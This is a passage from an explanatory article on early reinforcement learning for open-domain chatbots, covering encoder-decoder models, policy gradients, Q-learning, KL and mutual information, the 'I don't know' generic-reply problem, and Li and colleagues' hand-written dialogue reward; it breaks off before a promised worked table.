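# Early reinforcement learning for open-domain dialogue: hand-designed rewards, implicit human signals and KL control

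## Open-ended conversation as a reinforcement learning problem

Open-domain dialogue is conversation with no fixed task or topic, unlike booking a table or answering questions from a database. Around 2015, researchers began to build chatbots for it by training neural networks to imitate very large collections of human conversation. The replies were mostly grammatical but often had little content. Between 2016 and 2020, several groups tried to improve on imitation with reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions, receives a numerical reward for them, and shifts toward the actions that brought higher rewards. Some groups wrote the reward formula by hand. Others based the reward on people's reactions, such as how cheerful the person's next message was. This was before it became standard to learn the reward from human judgements of which of two answers is better.

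### The model that writes the replies

Most of these chatbots shared one design, the encoder-decoder model, also known as sequence-to-sequence or seq2seq. It consists of two recurrent neural networks, which process a text one word at a time and carry a running summary forward as a long list of numbers (a vector). The encoder runs through the incoming message and ends with a vector that stands for the whole of it. The decoder starts from that vector and writes the reply. At each position it computes a score for every word in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The chosen word goes back into the decoder as input for the next position, and so on until the model produces a marker for the end of the sentence. If $x$ is the message and $y_1, \dots, y_n$ are the words of the reply, the reply as a whole has probability

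$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} p(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}, x)$$

Suppose the model gives "fine" a probability of 0.3 as the first word, "thanks" 0.5 after that, and the end marker 0.8 after both. Then "fine thanks" has probability 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.12. Jiwei Li's dissertation, *Teaching Machines to Converse* (2020), points out that in the plain design, the message's influence on the decoder weakens as the reply grows. A common remedy is attention, which gives the decoder, at each position, a weighted mix of the encoder's vectors for the words of the message.

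Developers fit such a model by maximum likelihood, adjusting its parameters in many small steps to make the replies people gave as probable as possible. This means minimising the negative log-likelihood, $-\sum_t \log p(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}, x)$, over all the pairs in the data. Li, Monroe and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Generation*, used roughly 80 million pairs from OpenSubtitles, a collection of film subtitles, with the two preceding turns as the message. These data are rough because the files do not record who is speaking, so researchers treated each line as a turn and the next line as its reply, even where the scene had changed.

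This objective does not account for what happens after the reply. A reply that ends the conversation adds no extra loss if people often gave it. Because "I don't know" fits almost any question, the model gives it a high probability.

A trained model gives probabilities for the next word, and a separate procedure called decoding chooses the words. Greedy search takes the most probable word each time. Beam search keeps several partial replies, for example ten. At each step it extends each one with its ten most likely next words, then keeps the best ten of the resulting hundred. The result approximates the most probable reply. Sampling draws each word at random in proportion to its probability, so the same message can get different replies. If "I don't know" has probability 0.1 and every other reply has probability below 0.01, a good beam search will return "I don't know" almost every time,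 while sampling will return it about one time in ten. Reinforcement learning needs some randomness during training, because a program that always gives the same reply gets no evidence about whether another would have received a higher reward.

### State, action, reward

Reinforcement learning models problems as Markov decision processes, and *Neural Approaches to Conversational AI* (Gao, Galley and Li, 2018) describes every kind of dialogue system in these terms. At each step, an agent in state $s$ takes an action $a$, receives a reward $r$ and moves to a new state $s'$, with probabilities that depend only on $s$ and $a$. In open-domain chat, the state is the conversation so far, the action is the reply, and the new state is the old conversation plus that reply and the person's answer. A policy, $\pi(a \mid s)$, gives the probability of each action in each state, so a trained decoder is already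 a policy, though perhaps a poor one.

An episode is one conversation from beginning to end. Its return is the sum of the rewards along the way, usually with a discount $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that shrinks the later ones:

$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

If $\gamma = 0.9$ and the only reward in a conversation is 1, for the third reply, the return is 0.81. The aim is to find a policy with the highest expected return.

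Developers must choose how to define the state and the actions. Li and colleagues define the state as the last two turns and an action as one whole reply, which makes the set of actions infinite, since a reply can have any length. Other developers treat each word as an action, so that the state is the conversation plus the unfinished reply. The set of actions is then finite, some tens of thousands of words, but the episodes are much longer. This creates a credit assignment problem: if a person laughs after the fourth reply, it is hard to tell which of the eighty words before the laugh deserves the credit. The text is also only part of the true state. The person's mood and reasons for chatting affect what a good reply would be, but the chatbot has access to them only through what the person types.

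### Learning from the reward

Two families of algorithm turn rewards into a better policy. Policy-gradient methods change the parameters $\theta$ of the policy directly, in whatever direction raises the expected return $J$. The basic one is REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992. Without discounting, its estimate of that direction is

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\,(G_t - b)\right]$$

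where $G_t$ is the sum of the rewards from step $t$ onward and $b$ is a number called the baseline. In words: let the chatbot talk, with replies sampled from its own policy, and add up the reward that followed each reply. Then make the replies that did better than the baseline somewhat more probable, and those that did worse somewhat less, in proportion to the gap. The method needs no derivative of the reward. Any number will serve, whether it comes from a formula, a classifier or a person pressing a button, and this freedom made the method attractive for conversation.

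If two possible replies earn rewards of 10 and 11, training without a baseline raises the probability of whichever one the chatbot samples, so the worse reply can become more likely for some time by chance. Subtracting a baseline of 10.5 from the rewards means that sampling the worse reply lowers its probability, while sampling the better one raises it. The subtraction does not bias the gradient estimate, because the probabilities of all the actions always add up to one, so their gradients add up to zero and a constant baseline adds zero on average. Li and colleagues trained a second neural network to predict a suitable baseline from the message and the reply. The estimates are still noisy because each depends on the sum of rewards over many turns of conversation.

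Q-learning takes the other route and estimates values. $Q(s, a)$ stands for the return to be expected after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting as well as possible from then on. After every observed step the algorithm moves its estimate a fraction $\alpha$ of the way toward the Bellman target, $r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$, which is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action:

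$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right]$$

The policy then picks the action with the highest value. In principle, Q-learning can use steps $(s, a, r, s')$ from any source, including logs of another chatbot's conversations, which is why later work on recorded chats returned to it. Li and colleagues rejected it in 2016 because a Q-function is harder to initialize. Policy-gradient training can start from a model fitted by maximum likelihood, which already produces plausible replies. A Q-function has to output expected returns, which can differ from that model's outputs by orders of magnitude, and this makes the model's parameters a bad starting point.

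### Kullback-Leibler divergence and mutual information

The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how far a probability distribution $p$ departs from a reference distribution $q$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_i p_i \log \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

Suppose the reference model answers a question "yes" half the time and "no" half the time, and after reinforcement learning the policy answers "yes" 90% of the time. With natural logarithms, the divergence of the policy from the reference is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.37. It is zero only if the two agree exactly, and it would be infinite if the policy gave any probability to an answer that the reference rules out. The divergence is not symmetric, and that of the reference from the policy is about 0.51. The core of KL control is a penalty on the policy's divergence from the reference, which keeps a chatbot's output near ordinary language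 while it is trained to increase reward. Maximum-likelihood training also minimises a divergence, but with the human data as $p$ in place of the policy and the model as $q$ in place of the reference.

Mutual information measures how much one variable tells about another, here how much a reply reveals about the message that prompted it:

$$I(X;Y) = \sum_{x,y} p(x,y) \log \frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}$$

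In a simple example, two messages, "How old are you?" and "Where are you going?", are equally common, and the two replies are "Sixteen" and "Home". If the fitting reply follows 80% of the time, each fitting pair has probability 0.4 and each mismatched pair 0.1, so the mutual information is 0.8 × log(0.4/0.25) + 0.2 × log(0.1/0.25) ≈ 0.19. If the fitting reply always followed, it would be log 2, about 0.69. If the chatbot answered "I don't know" to both messages, it would be zero, because the reply would not depend on the message.

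Chatbot researchers mostly use the pointwise mutual information between a single message $x$ and reply $y$, which *Teaching Machines to Converse* writes as $\log p(y \mid x) - \log p(y)$. A reply scores well if it is much more likely after this message than in general. If "Home" has an 80% chance of following "Where are you going?" and a 50% chance of being the reply overall, its score is $\log(0.8/0.5)$, or about 0.47.

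### Dialogue systems with a task

By 2016, reinforcement learning had been used for almost twenty years in task-oriented dialogue systems, which help a person complete a specific task. Kwan, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Recent Advances and Challenges in Reinforcement Learning Methods*, credit Esther Levin, Roberto Pieraccini and Wieland Eckert with being the first to treat such a system's choices as a Markov decision process, in 1997.

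Marilyn Walker's ELVIS, a system from AT&T's laboratories, read people their email over the telephone. In *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Dialogue Strategy Selection*, Walker (2000) let it choose among a few ready-made strategies: two ways of sharing the initiative between system and caller, three ways of summarising a folder and three ways of reading out several matching messages. Seventy-three people each did three email tasks while ELVIS chose among these strategies at random. Walker applied Q-learning to the resulting 219 conversations and tested the learned policy in 18 conversations with six new users. It did significantly better than the random policy, though the test was small.

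NJFun, a telephone guide to things to do in New Jersey, had the simpler task of getting an activity, a place and a time of day from the caller and then querying its database. In *Optimizing Dialogue Management with Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Litman and colleagues (2000) fixed every obvious decision in advance and used learning to decide whether to ask an open question ("How may I help you?") or a narrow one, and whether to check that the speech recogniser had heard correctly. In the revised text of the paper, seven features, such as the recogniser's confidence and the number of times the system had already asked, represent the conversation as one of 62 possible states. The system had a choice between two actions in 42 of them, which makes 2⁴², or about 4.4 trillion, possible policies.

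NJFun chose its actions at random during training. The researchers counted how often each action in each state led to each next state, computed the best policy for the resulting decision process, and deployed it. Singh and colleagues report that this policy raised callers' task completion rate.

Open conversation lacks the conditions that made this feasible. Random choice did no harm in NJFun because people had written all the prompts so that any sequence of choices made sense to the caller. Choosing words at random produces gibberish, and a vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 10⁴⁷ different ten-word replies. Counting worked in NJFun because its 62 states recurred often, whereas an open conversation more than a few turns long has probably never occurred before. Li and colleagues say the older methods were hard to extend to chat because they depended on hand-built templates, states and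 rewards for each new domain.

The lack of a clear success signal in open-ended conversation is a harder problem. In a task-oriented system such as NJFun, a caller either gets the right winery or does not. Even with a task, success is not simple to measure. Walker argued that user satisfaction, task completion and effort are each misleading alone, and fitted a combined measure to data from real users. In the survey by Gao and colleagues, the usual reward for a task-oriented system includes keeping the number of turns low. For a chatbot, the reward is engagement, which they measure by the number of turns, so longer conversations score higher. But a long chat may come from an interested person or a confused one, and the number of turns does not distinguish them.

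### The period in outline

- 2015: Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le apply the encoder-decoder model to conversation in *A Neural Conversational Model*.
- 2016: Jiwei Li, Michel Galley and colleagues use mutual information to get less generic replies, in *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*.
- 2016: Li, Monroe and colleagues train a chatbot by policy gradient on hand-written rewards, in conversations between two simulated agents.
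- 2017: Li and colleagues replace the hand-written reward with a classifier that tries to tell human replies from generated ones, in *Adversarial Learning for Neural Dialogue Generation*.
- 2017: Iulian Serban and colleagues, in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Chatbot*, use reinforcement learning to pick among candidate replies for live users in Amazon's Alexa Prize competition.
- 2017: Natasha Jaques and colleagues apply KL control to neural sequence models in *Sequence Tutor*, on melodies and molecules and not yet on dialogue.
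- 2019: Tiancheng Zhao and colleagues let a learned code for the whole reply serve as the action, in *Rethinking Action Spaces for Reinforcement Learning in End-to-end Dialog Agents*.
- 2019: Jaques and colleagues learn from recorded human chats, with rewards such as the sentiment of people's replies, in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*.
- 2020: Abdelrhman Saleh and colleagues move the decision from the word to the utterance in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Open-Domain Dialog*.
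- 2020: Jaques and colleagues test the offline approach on live conversations in *Human-centric Dialog Training via Offline Reinforcement Learning*.

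## Generic replies and why likelihood training produces them

A generic reply, of which "I don't know" is the standard example, fits almost any message and adds nothing to the conversation. Li, Galley and colleagues (2015), in *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, showed how strongly maximum-likelihood training favours such replies. They trained a model on 20 million pairs of consecutive lines from OpenSubtitles. For each question, they ran a beam search that kept 200 partial replies, then ranked the finished ones by average log-probability per word. These are some of the replies to "How old are you?". The researchers picked the last three by hand from further down the list.

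| Reply | Average log-probability per word |
|---|---|
| I don't know. | −0.79 |
| I'm fine. | −1.06 |
| I'm all right. | −1.17 |
| I'm not sure. | −1.17 |
| Twenty-five. | −1.64 |
| Five. | −1.66 |
| Eight. | −1.71 |

An average log-likelihood of −0.79 corresponds to a probability of about 0.45 per word, and −1.64 to about 0.19. The model could produce an age, but it ranked "I'm fine" higher. For "what is your name", it ranked "Oh, my god!" above "My name is Robert". In a test on film scripts, four stock sentences made up 32% of everything the model generated: "I don't know", a longer version of it, a remark that something is a bad idea, and "Oh my god". Only 0.45% of sentences in the training data contained "I don't know".

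Generic replies are easy to confuse with other faults of chatbots from this period, such as repetition within a reply ("come on, come on") and replies unrelated to the message. In *Measuring the 'I don't know' Problem through the Lens of Gricean Quantity*, Khayrallah and Sedoc (2020) separate these faults using the philosopher Paul Grice's rules of cooperative conversation. If the question is "What color is grass?", "I like pizza" breaks the rule of relevance and "Grass is purple" breaks the rule of truth. "I don't know" breaks the rule of quantity, which asks speakers to be informative, but only if the speaker could have given a better answer.

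Lack of variety is a separate problem from lack of content. Zhang, Galley and colleagues (2018) point out in *Generating Informative and Diverse Conversational Responses via Adversarial Information Maximization* that a chatbot could vary its wording endlessly ("I haven't a clue", "I haven't the foggiest") and still tell people nothing. Another might always give the same reply, such as "I like music", even though that reply has some content.

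### The usual explanation, step by step

Generic replies are common in recorded conversation and follow many different messages, so likelihood training raises their probability after almost any message. Specific replies each get a smaller share, because a question like "What did you do today?" has thousands of sensible answers and the model has to divide its probability among them. Decoding then searches for the single most probable reply, which is the generic one, even if most of the probability is on other replies.

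Suppose that after some message a model gives "I don't know" a probability of 0.2 and gives each of a thousand specific replies 0.0008, for a total of 0.8. Sampling returns a specific reply four times out of five, but a good beam search returns "I don't know" every time, because it is 250 times as probable as any other reply.

Beam search compares strings of words without regard to meaning. If the thousand specific replies were different phrasings of only three answers, each answer would have a total probability of about 0.27, more than "I don't know", but the search would still return "I don't know".

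The case also explains why a cruder search can do better. Suppose 300 of the specific replies begin with "My" and none of the others begins with "I". Then "My" has a probability of 0.24 as the first word, against 0.2 for "I". Greedy search takes "My" and can no longer produce "I don't know", while beam search keeps both openings and finds the generic reply. Li and colleagues observed this on Twitter data. The number of different words in the output divided by the total number of words, their measure of variety, was 0.032 for greedy search and 0.023 for a beam of 200. Greedy search also had a slightly higher BLEU score, which measures how many short word sequences a reply shares with human-written replies.

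If people really answer "I don't know" a fifth of the time, 0.2 is the correct probability in this example, and the problem comes only from the decoding. The ranking in the table suggests that the model also overestimates the probability of generic replies, since film characters are unlikely to answer "How old are you?" with "I'm fine" more often than with any particular age. The four steps do not explain this error. Part of the cause may be the subtitle pairs whose two lines come from different scenes. In these pairs any line can follow any message, which raises the probability of frequent lines the most.

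### Is the cause in the data?

Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Neural Response Generation Models Prefer Universal Replies?*, tried to derive the effect formally. They split the loss on a reply $y$ to a message $x$ into a cost for choosing the set of words $S(y)$ and a cost for putting them in order:

$$-\log p(y \mid x) = -\log p(S(y) \mid x) - \log p(y \mid S(y), x)$$

One example is the message "I would add Metropolis to the list", about Fritz Lang's film. Its possible replies include praise for the film, a remark about the director and a question about whether it came from a book, whereas two French translations of the message are nearly identical. When replies vary this much, the best strategy for choosing words is to follow their overall frequency, which favors common words over "director". For the part of the training loss that comes from word order, Wu and colleagues argue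 that training on any reply that is not generic mostly teaches grammar, with little influence from the message. Their derivation assumes that the words of a reply are chosen independently, which is not true of a decoder, and it relies on rough approximations about word frequencies. It makes the tendency toward generic replies plausible but does not show how large it is.

Wei, Lu and colleagues (2017), in *Why Do Neural Dialog Systems Generate Short and Meaningless Replies?*, tested whether the problem arises because many replies suit one message. If so, a translation system should develop it when its data have the same property. They trained the same encoder-decoder design on 221,000 exchanges from film scripts and on 5.8 million English-German sentence pairs. The chatbot's replies were 81% as long as the human ones, while the translations were 99% as long. They then retrained the translation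 system with some of the German sentences shuffled, which paired the corresponding English sentences with random partners. The translations fell to 98% of human length with a quarter of the pairs shuffled, 97% with half, 93% with three quarters and 74% with all of them. Their vocabulary also became narrower and more common at each step.

The direction of the effect is clear, and Wei and colleagues claim only that it "could be one cause". The size of the effect supports the theory less well. With three quarters of the translation data scrambled, the translations still fell less short of the human length than the chatbot's replies did. They fell further short only when no pair matched. A random German sentence is also not a plausible translation, whereas a question can have many good replies, so the experiment may reveal more about noise than about open-endedness.

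If the data are the problem, changing them should help. Csaky, Purgai and Recski (2019), in *Improving Neural Conversational Models with Entropy-Based Data Filtering*, scored each message $s$ by the entropy of the replies $t_i$ that follow it in the data:

$$H(s) = -\sum_i p(t_i \mid s) \log_2 p(t_i \mid s)$$

"Improving Neural Conversational Models with Entropy-Based Data Filtering" scores each message by the variety of replies it gets. A message that occurs three times with three different replies has an entropy of log₂ 3, or about 1.58, while one that always gets the same reply has an entropy of zero. The paper scores replies in the same way, by the variety of messages that come before them, so "I don't know" gets a high value. It then deletes pairs with an entropy above 1 from DailyDialog, a set of 13,000 everyday conversations written for learners of English, and trains a transformer,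 an encoder-decoder model that uses attention instead of a recurrent network, on the remaining pairs.

Deleting the pairs with a high-entropy reply removed 7% of the data. A model trained on the remaining pairs gave longer replies, averaging 10.9 words instead of 8.6, and beat the model trained on all the data on 16 of 17 automatic measures. The exception was the share of distinct words, which fell slightly. Deleting open-ended messages helped less than deleting generic replies. This is some evidence against the idea that models give generic replies mainly because probability is spread over many specific ones, since that spread occurs with open-ended messages.

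No person rated the replies, though, and the automatic measures are doubtful. Most of them kept rising or stayed level long after the model had begun to overfit, fitting the training examples more closely while its loss on new ones rose. On noisier Twitter data, replies drawn at random from the training set scored higher than the trained models on some measures.

### Over-confidence and the search for the peak

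Jiang and de Rijke (2018), in *Why are Sequence-to-Sequence Models So Dull?*, suspected the probabilities themselves. They looked at the decoder's output for one message and found that the probability of the top word kept growing from one position to the next, as if each safe choice made the next one safer. They called this model over-confidence: the model puts most of the probability on a few words and gets them wrong. The remedy they proposed, but did not test in that paper, adds a bonus for uncertainty to the loss at each word:

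$$-\log p(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}, x) - \beta H_t$$

Here $H_t$ is the entropy of the model's distribution over the next word and $\beta$ sets the size of the bonus.

Jiang, Ren and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Neural Response Diversity with Frequency-Aware Cross-Entropy Loss*, tested it and attributed the over-confidence to frequent words. These words appear so often in the training data that they contribute most of the total loss, so training concentrates on them. As evidence, they report that "i" began 74% of their model's replies on validation data but only 14% of the human replies in the training data.

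That comparison is weaker evidence of over-confidence than it seems. If a model gives "i" a probability of 0.14 as the first word after every message, the same as the human rate, and gives every other word a lower probability, greedy search will open every reply with "i". A gap between 14% and 74% can therefore come from decoding alone.

Comparing the remedies gives better evidence. Jiang and colleagues continued training an already trained model with different losses, then measured the number of different word pairs as a share of all words generated. On OpenSubtitles, the ordinary loss gave 14.2%, a bonus for uncertainty 15.6%, a variant of that bonus 18.6%, and a loss that gives less weight to words the model already overuses 20.5%. On Twitter, the ordinary loss gave 17.5%, the two uncertainty versions 18.2% and 18.7%, and the frequency-weighted loss 24.2%. So giving less weight to overused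 words increased variety more than making the model less certain did. In pairwise comparisons of 1,000 Twitter replies, judges preferred the frequency-weighted model 39% of the time and the plain one 22% of the time. Jiang and colleagues report that training with the frequency-weighted loss is less stable.

In their experiments, extra training with smaller batches and the ordinary loss raised the original model's score on OpenSubtitles from 8.6% to 14.2%, more than several purpose-built remedies achieved. An undertrained baseline can therefore make such remedies look more effective than they are.

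Others blame the search for the most probable output. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2020), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, compared ways of decoding from GPT-2, a much larger language model, and found that beam search produced repetitive text with far higher probabilities than human writing has. People do not write the most probable next word each time. Sampling from the whole distribution also failed, because the thousands of very unlikely words together have enough probability to derail a passage. They proposed nucleus sampling, which draws only from the smallest set of words whose probabilities add up to a chosen total such as 0.95. They tested it on continuing passages of text, not on conversation, but the argument also applies to the worked case, where sampling alone is enough to get specific replies.

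Li and colleagues considered sampling but rejected it because they thought it better to find a proper objective and optimise it exactly than to add noise to an inadequate one.

### Relative Utterance Quantity

Most of these studies measured how varied the output was, and none directly measured how a model ranks the generic reply. Khayrallah and Sedoc designed a test for this, Relative Utterance Quantity. For each message, it compares the model's scores for "I don't know." and for the reply the person gave, each divided by the length of that reply. The result is the share of messages for which the human reply scores higher. The test needs no decoding and can run on the training data, where one would expect a model to score the reply it was trained on above a stock phrase.

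They trained transformers on DailyDialog and on a version filtered with Csaky and colleagues' method. For each dataset, they compared standard settings with the best ones from a large search over vocabulary size, learning rate, label smoothing and dropout. Label smoothing moves a little probability in the training target from the correct word to all the others, and dropout switches off random parts of the network during training to discourage memorising. Crowdworkers rated replies from 1 to 5.

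| Model | Human reply wins, training data | Human reply wins, test data | Coherence | Interestingness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full data, standard settings | 28.5% | 12.2% | 3.5 | 2.6 |
| Full data, tuned | 95.3% | 35.7% | 3.8 | 2.7 |
| Filtered data, standard settings | 37.9% | 15.5% | 3.3 | 2.8 |
| Filtered data, tuned | 89.2% | 30.7% | 3.1 | 3.3 |

With standard settings, the model scored "I don't know" higher than the human reply on 71.5% of the messages it had trained on. Filtering helped a little, and tuning helped a lot. Khayrallah and Sedoc conclude that the problem is in the model and that developers should fix it there or in the data, before decoding.

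The meaning of the 95.3% is open to doubt, because a perfect model could fail this test. In the worked case, where the model's probabilities are right, every specific reply has a probability of 0.0008 and would lose to "I don't know" at 0.2 if the two were about the same length. A model can pass the test on training data by memorising which reply belongs to which message. This is feasible in DailyDialog, where 60,000 of the 72,000 different messages occur with only one reply, according to Csaky and colleagues. The tuned model's main dropout rate was zero, against 0.4 for the standard one, and on test messages the human reply won only 35.7% of the time.

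People barely noticed the improvement. Interestingness rose from 2.6 to 2.7, compared with 4.0 for human replies, and in head-to-head comparisons the judges preferred the tuned model 36.5% of the time and the standard one 36.3%. The test detects models that rank the stock phrase too high, but a model can score well on it without being a good conversation partner.

### Scoring replies by mutual information

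Li and colleagues kept the likelihood-trained model and changed the rule for choosing among its replies. Instead of the most probable reply $T$ to a message $S$, they looked for the one with the highest pointwise mutual information, $\log p(T \mid S) - \log p(T)$. An ordinary language model can estimate the second term, and a weight $\lambda$ controls how much it counts:

$$\text{score}(T) = \log p(T \mid S) - \lambda \log p(T)$$

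Suppose a generic reply has $\log p(T \mid S) = -2.0$ and $\log p(T) = -2.5$, and a specific reply has $-4.0$ and $-7.0$. The score $\log p(T \mid S) - \lambda \log p(T)$ is then $-2.0 + 2.5\lambda$ for the generic reply and $-4.0 + 7.0\lambda$ for the specific one, so they tie at $\lambda \approx 0.44$. The generic reply scores higher at $\lambda = 0.3$ ($-1.25$ against $-1.9$), and the specific reply scores higher at $\lambda = 0.5$ ($-0.5$ against $-0.75$).

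Bayes' theorem gives another version of the score. It says that $\log p(T) = \log p(T \mid S) + \log p(S) - \log p(S \mid T)$. Substituting this into the score gives

$$(1-\lambda)\log p(T \mid S) + \lambda \log p(S \mid T) - \lambda \log p(S)$$

The last term is the same for every reply to a given message, so it can be dropped. The remaining terms combine the probability of the reply given the message with the backward probability, which is that of the message given the reply. The backward probability is low for "I don't know" because almost any message could have come before it. If the message in the example has $\log p(S) = -6$, the backward log-probabilities are −5.5 for the generic reply and −3.0 for the specific one. At $\lambda = 0.5$ the scores are −3.75 and −3.5, the same gap of 0.25 as before. In practice the two versions can rank replies differently, because the backward probability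 comes from a separate network trained with messages and replies swapped.

Subtracting $\log p(T)$ penalises fluent language along with dull language, and the search tended to return ungrammatical replies. Li and colleagues therefore applied the penalty only to the first few words, reasoning that the opening largely determines the rest and that bad grammar tends to appear later. The backward probability is not available until the reply is complete, so they generated a long list of candidates with ordinary beam search and reranked it. They also added a term for length and chose the weights that gave the best BLEU score on development data.

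On Twitter conversations, with 23 million training examples for the first four systems, the results were:

| System | BLEU | Different words / all words | Different word pairs / all words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood, beam search | 4.31 | 0.023 | 0.107 |
| Likelihood, greedy search | 4.51 | 0.032 | 0.148 |
| Subtracting the reply's own probability | 4.86 | 0.033 | 0.175 |
| Adding the backward probability | 5.22 | 0.051 | 0.270 |
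| Older phrase-based system with neural reranking | 4.44 | 0.101 | 0.358 |

Judges compared 1,000 pairs of replies and favoured the backward version over plain beam search by a margin of 0.11, with a confidence interval of 0.07 to 0.14. They were told to prefer the more specific reply, so the test favoured the kind of reply the method was designed to produce. The older system, which adapted phrase-based machine translation to chat and learned from about 50 million examples, had the most varied vocabulary of any system. It still lost to the backward version by 0.28, so a varied vocabulary alone was not enough to make judges prefer its replies.

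On OpenSubtitles, subtracting the reply's own probability raised BLEU from 1.28 to 1.74, while the backward version reached 1.44. Li and colleagues attribute the backward version's lower score to its candidate list. If beam search has produced 200 variations on "I don't know", reranking them can't help much. The new top answers to "How old are you?" included "Twenty-eight" and "Twenty-four", but also "Long".

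Jiang and colleagues later found that both scores produced less variety on OpenSubtitles than the plain model after its extra training, though they were testing their own implementation of a rival method. The backward score also rewards replies that copy the message, because copying makes the message very easy to predict. This problem later reappeared in the chatbot DialoGPT.

Zhang and colleagues objected that Li and colleagues used mutual information only at test time, so the model itself never learned to produce informative replies. Their method, adversarial information maximisation, builds it into training. The exact quantity is out of reach because it requires the true probability of the message given the model's reply. They replace it with a learned backward network $q(S \mid T)$, which can only underestimate the quantity:

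$$I(S;T) \ge H(S) + \mathbb{E}\left[\log q(S \mid T)\right]$$

The inequality holds because the two sides differ by a Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is never negative. $H(S)$, the entropy of the messages, depends only on the data, so raising the last term raises a lower bound on the mutual information. To keep replies varied, the method adds adversarial training, in which another network learns to tell human replies from generated ones and the chatbot learns to make them harder to distinguish. A dual version trains the backward network in the same way. The information term reaches the chatbot through REINFORCE, so this method already treats mutual information as a reward in training.

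On two million exchanges from Reddit, the share of distinct word pairs in the output was 0.153 for the plain model, 0.127 for Li and colleagues' backward score, 0.220 for the dual version and 0.616 for people. Seven judges compared replies to each of 600 messages. They preferred the dual version to Li and colleagues' method for informativeness by 51.6% to 48.4%, a small but statistically significant difference, and rated the two level on relevance. The simpler version without the dual objective was indistinguishable from reranking, and human replies beat the dual version by 61.5% to 38.5%. The dual version took about 3.5 times as much computation to train as the plain model.

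### Which part of the problem needs a reward

If the model's probabilities are right and the mistake is searching for the most likely reply, sampling or mutual information scoring can produce specific replies without retraining. If the model makes "I don't know" more likely than it is in human conversation, sampling will also return it too often, and the data, loss or training settings have to change. Csaky, Jiang, Khayrallah and their colleagues all reduced the problem in these ways without reinforcement learning.

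None of these remedies can supply a preference that the pairs of messages and replies do not contain. If half of the thousand specific replies in the earlier example, each with a probability of 0.0008, keep a person talking and the other half end the conversation, likelihood scores them equally. Mutual information separates them only by how closely each one fits the message, and a cutting remark can fit very closely. The two halves differ in what happens after the reply, so a developer who wants to favor the good half needs a measure of how conversations turn out. The developer could also filter the data by such a measure, but that would still require defining a reward.

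So generic replies alone are a weak argument for reinforcement learning. A better one is that each reply affects the rest of the conversation. The experiments above don't show how much that effect matters, because they all scored replies one at a time, with little or no earlier conversation, and no judge talked with any of the chatbots.

### Sameness in current language models

Current models rarely fall back on "I don't know", but their answers can still be too similar. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Liwei Jiang, Yuanjun Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 26,000 open-ended requests that people had made to chatbots and studied how much the answers of many language models resemble one another. In one test, 25 models each wrote 50 answers to "Write a metaphor about time". Nearly all of the 1,250 answers fell into two groups, a larger one about time as a river and a smaller one about time as a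 weaver. These answers have content but lack variety, like those of the chatbot that always says it likes music and never jazz.

The models in that test used nucleus sampling with p = 0.9. The result therefore differs from the 2015 problem, in which the distribution contained specific replies but beam search did not select them. In this test the distribution itself is narrow, and models from different companies favor the same replies.

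Jiayi Zhang, Simon Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, trace much of this sameness to training on human preferences. Raters tend to favour the more familiar of two answers even when both are equally good, and a model trained on their choices shifts toward its most typical answer. On this account, the reward itself causes the sameness. Without retraining the model, they ask it for several answers at once, each with its probability, and pick among those.

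## Rewards written by hand

To train a chatbot to prefer replies that help the rest of a conversation, developers have to measure that help as a number. In 2016 Li and colleagues wrote a formula for this. They assumed that a good reply is easy to answer, adds something new and fits what came before, and they gave each property its own term. A program can compute the whole reward from the text, so the chatbot can practise without anyone rating its conversations.

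### The formula

Let $a$ be the new reply, $m$ the message it answers and $u$ the previous turn by the same speaker. The first term, ease of answering, relies on a list $S$ of eight dull phrases that chatbots of the time often produced, such as "I have no idea" and "I don't know what you are talking about". An ordinary likelihood-trained model estimates how probable each phrase is as an answer to $a$:

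$$r_1 = -\frac{1}{8} \sum_{s \in S} \frac{1}{N_s} \log p(s \mid a)$$

$N_s$ is the number of words in phrase $s$. The term is large when the other speaker is unlikely to say one of the dull phrases next, and it does not check whether $a$ itself is dull. Eight phrases do not cover every way of being dull. Li and colleagues argue that other dull replies lie close to these eight in the model's vector space, so a chatbot that avoids the listed ones should also avoid most of the rest, but they did not test this.

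The second term, information flow, is meant to stop a speaker from repeating itself. It compares the vectors $h_u$ and $h_a$ that the encoder produces for the speaker's last two turns:

$$r_2 = -\log \cos(h_u, h_a) = -\log \frac{h_u \cdot h_a}{\|h_u\|\,\|h_a\|}$$

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. A speaker who says the same thing twice gets a reward of −log 1 = 0, and one whose two turns have a cosine of 0.5 gets about 0.69.

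Semantic coherence, the third term, adds the forward and backward log-probabilities from mutual information scoring, each divided by the length of the text it predicts:

$$r_3 = \frac{1}{N_a} \log p(a \mid u, m) + \frac{1}{N_m} \log p_{\text{back}}(m \mid a)$$

Li and colleagues included it because a reply could do well on the other two terms and still be ungrammatical or unrelated to the message. Log-probabilities are never positive, so the best possible value is zero. The full reward is a weighted sum:

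$$r = 0.25\,r_1 + 0.25\,r_2 + 0.5\,r_3$$

The mutual information system answered "How old are you?" with "I'm 16.", and the chatbot trained on this reward answered with "I'm 16, why are you asking?" Li and colleagues published the replies without their reward values, so the following table uses invented probabilities and cosines to show how the reward is calculated.

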